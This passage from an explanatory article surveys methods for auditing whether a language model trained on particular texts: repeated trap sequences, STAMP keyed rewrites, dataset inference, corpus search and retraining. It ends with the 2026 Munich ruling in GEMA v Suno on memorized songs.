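The model saw each copy of a trap twice during training, so 1,000 repetitions meant 2,000 exposures. Even then, only the longest traps were reasonably detectable. Repeating a 100-token trap 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens to a book, more than the 98,000 in the average book in the experiment. So much added text is hard to justify in a novel, but a news site could spread hidden copies over many articles. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a web crawler collects text from an invisible page element.

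Unusual wording made the traps easier to detect. Among the 100-token traps with 1,000 repetitions, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to 0.8 for the least predictable. This may partly explain why BLOOM needed far fewer copies of the hashes, but BLOOM is also about 135 times as large as CroissantLLM.

Deduplication threatens any mark that depends on repetition. Removing duplicate documents leaves the traps in place, but a search for repeated passages can find them. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes inserting slightly different versions of a trap. In Shilov and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, these near-copies were almost as effective as exact copies.

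### Marking many documents once

A publisher with many documents can avoid repetition by combining weak evidence from all of them. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, have a language model rewrite each document several times, with a different secret key for each version. At every step, the key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the rewriting model slightly favours words from one of them. The publisher releases one version and keeps the others private. For each document i, the auditor then computes

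d_i = (perplexity of the public version) − (average perplexity of the private versions).

A t-test shows whether the average difference is below zero, as expected if the model trained on the public versions. An easy or well-known subject lowers the perplexity of all versions, so its effect largely cancels out in the difference.

To test the method, the researchers continued training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens that contained four rewritten benchmarks. Each benchmark item appeared once. The table gives p-values for their method, for the same method without the secret keys, and for an earlier method, dataset inference, with two choices of non-members.

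| Benchmark | STAMP | STAMP without keys | Dataset inference, private rewrites | Dataset inference, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.00012 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| ARC, harder part | 0.00028 | 0.0051 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| MMLU | 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K | 0.0000066 | 0.0014 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

The comparison works only if the public and private versions come from the same process. When Rastogi and colleagues compared original human text with model-written versions, a word-counting classifier separated them with an AUC above 0.8 on four of five benchmarks. It could not distinguish versions that differed only in their keys. In 12 tests on text that the model had not seen, the p-values ranged from 0.07 to 0.73. All were above 0.05, but 12 tests are too few to confirm a false positive rate of 5%.

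The auditor again needs token probabilities and a publisher who prepared in advance. A positive result is evidence that the model trained on the released versions as a group, or on copies of them, but it does not show which individual documents were included. The method is of little use for canonical text such as the Gettysburg Address, because rewriting it produces a different text.

Another test needs only the model's output, because a model trained on marked text tends to favour the same words in its own writing. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected this when 5% of the training text was marked, but few publishers could supply that much of a pretraining corpus.

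### Dataset inference without planted marks

Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained a model on a whole collection of texts. The usual method compares the model's scores for the collection with its scores for held-out texts of the same kind, such as unpublished drafts. This requires both sets of texts and access to the model's probabilities.

Under ideal conditions, with their comparison model, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting a single exposure at a 5% false positive rate. They needed 14 pairs with a model that had seen the same data in a different order, and 87 with the public checkpoint from before that training stage.

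These numbers apply only to well-matched texts. When the researchers compared Stack Exchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted into the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in over 99.9% of trials, because training on other arXiv papers had made these easier to predict. A larger sample would make the wrong answer more certain. Published articles can also be easier to predict than unpublished drafts, because a final version is usually more polished and other pages may quote it.

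Synthetic substitutes have similar limits. Yang and colleagues describe a method that trains a generative model on known members and uses its output as non-members. It then measures how easily a classifier can tell the two apart without using the model under test. A generator can imitate the style of a famous speech, but it cannot produce a speech that is quoted on thousands of pages yet absent from the training data.

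An auditor can also look for unusual behaviour instead of exact matches. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) combine hundreds of measurements of how a model responds to a table of data. Their external audit flags tables whose results look unusual compared with those of tables known to be absent from the training data. Their best AUC was 0.99, but results varied between models, and they did not test text. A similar test for text could flag a famous speech as unusual even if the disputed copy was never in the training data.

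### Searching the corpus or retraining the model

If the developer has released the training corpus, an auditor can search it for the document. The index that Xu and colleagues built can count and return the documents that contain a string. It also makes metadata searchable, so if the metadata include web addresses, an auditor can find which 40 of a speech's 2,000 copies came from one archive. Tests that rely only on the model's behaviour can't do this for unmarked text. The index takes up less than half as much space as the corpus, and a short search takes under half a second.

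A match proves that the corpus contains that copy, but not that the model was trained on it, unless the developer used the whole corpus. The Olmo 3 team, for example, did not. A match also doesn't show how much the copy contributed when 1,960 others were available.

To measure what a source contributed, researchers have to retrain the model without it. Banaei and colleagues could do this for one training stage because the Allen Institute had released the starting checkpoint, the data and the random seed that fixed the data's order. They changed only 0.2% of the positions in the sequence. Such an experiment supports claims about the combined effect of the changed documents.

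The effect of inserted arXiv papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32. At a false positive rate of 1%, the researchers detected 6% of the papers after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The last three figures are rough because each comes from only about 100 pairs.

This design can work even for text already in the training data. When the researchers inserted Wikipedia pages that were already there, the AUC for identifying the pages with the extra exposure was 0.957. A speech with thousands of copies is a harder case, because retraining without one archive's copies may barely change the model.

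### Checking whether a removal worked

Developers can remove a source by filtering it out before training or by unlearning, which means modifying a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. In either case, the model may still have learned the source's content from copies and quotations elsewhere in its training data. In a 2025 experiment, Liu and colleagues deleted exact copies of passages from the training data and retrained a model, which still completed about 40% of those passages.

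A model can also improve on a document by training on related ones. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, about two thirds of the improvement on inserted arXiv papers came from training on similar papers. If the researchers had left out just one of the inserted papers, the model would probably still have shown most of its improvement on that paper, even though none of the others was a copy of it.

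Later training can also weaken the evidence when nothing has been removed. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the stage's roughly 24,000 updates had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. Across all documents inserted once, about 89% of the average remaining effect was left after the instruction training that followed. A fall in a document's likelihood alone therefore doesn't show that a developer removed it.

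A removal audit should first search whatever training data are available for copies, quotations and rewritten versions. The best comparison is a model retrained without any of them. If the source contained random codes, the auditor can also rank these under the new model. If a published code still ranks among the first five of 1,000, some marked text probably remained in the training data. If it ranks 500th, the removal may have worked, or the test may have been too weak to detect the code even before removal. Running the same test on the original model would help distinguish these explanations.

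Negative results need this kind of check because audits are often unreliable. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of contamination audits on 25 models in which only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

### The songs in GEMA v Suno

Zhang and colleagues allow one remaining exception, which is extraction. If an auditor tries P prompts, and each has U plausible, equally likely continuations, the chance that the model produces the disputed text by luck is at most about P/U. With 1,000 prompts and a trillion continuations, the chance is at most about one in a billion. But the continuations are not equally likely if the model has learned the text from other copies, as it may well have with a famous work.

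In July 2026, a court in Munich considered what such output means for copyright. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued the US company Suno, whose model generates songs from short descriptions. The case concerned six hits, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". GEMA argued that the model had memorized substantial parts of existing songs, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*.

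The court largely agreed with GEMA. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), it held that the model contains copies of the songs because users can retrieve them. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music with some loss of detail. A UK court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

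Which copy Suno had used mattered for the training itself, though not for the finding of memorization. The court found that Suno lacked lawful access to the songs because it had taken them from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions. The model's output could not have shown where the copies came from, since hit songs are available from many sources. A rank test could not have helped either, because the songs were released without random marks, years before Suno existed. In a lawsuit, other evidence can fill such gaps. Suno denied copying the works directly, but *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de, notes that the company admitted using "Forever Young" during development.

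The ruling forbids Suno to reproduce the six songs or train on them without permission, and requires it to disclose related profits. The ruling was not yet final when the court announced it on 31 July 2026, and damages were still undecided. GEMA had also won a case against OpenAI over song lyrics in the same court in November 2025, but that judgment was still under appeal at the time of the Suno ruling.
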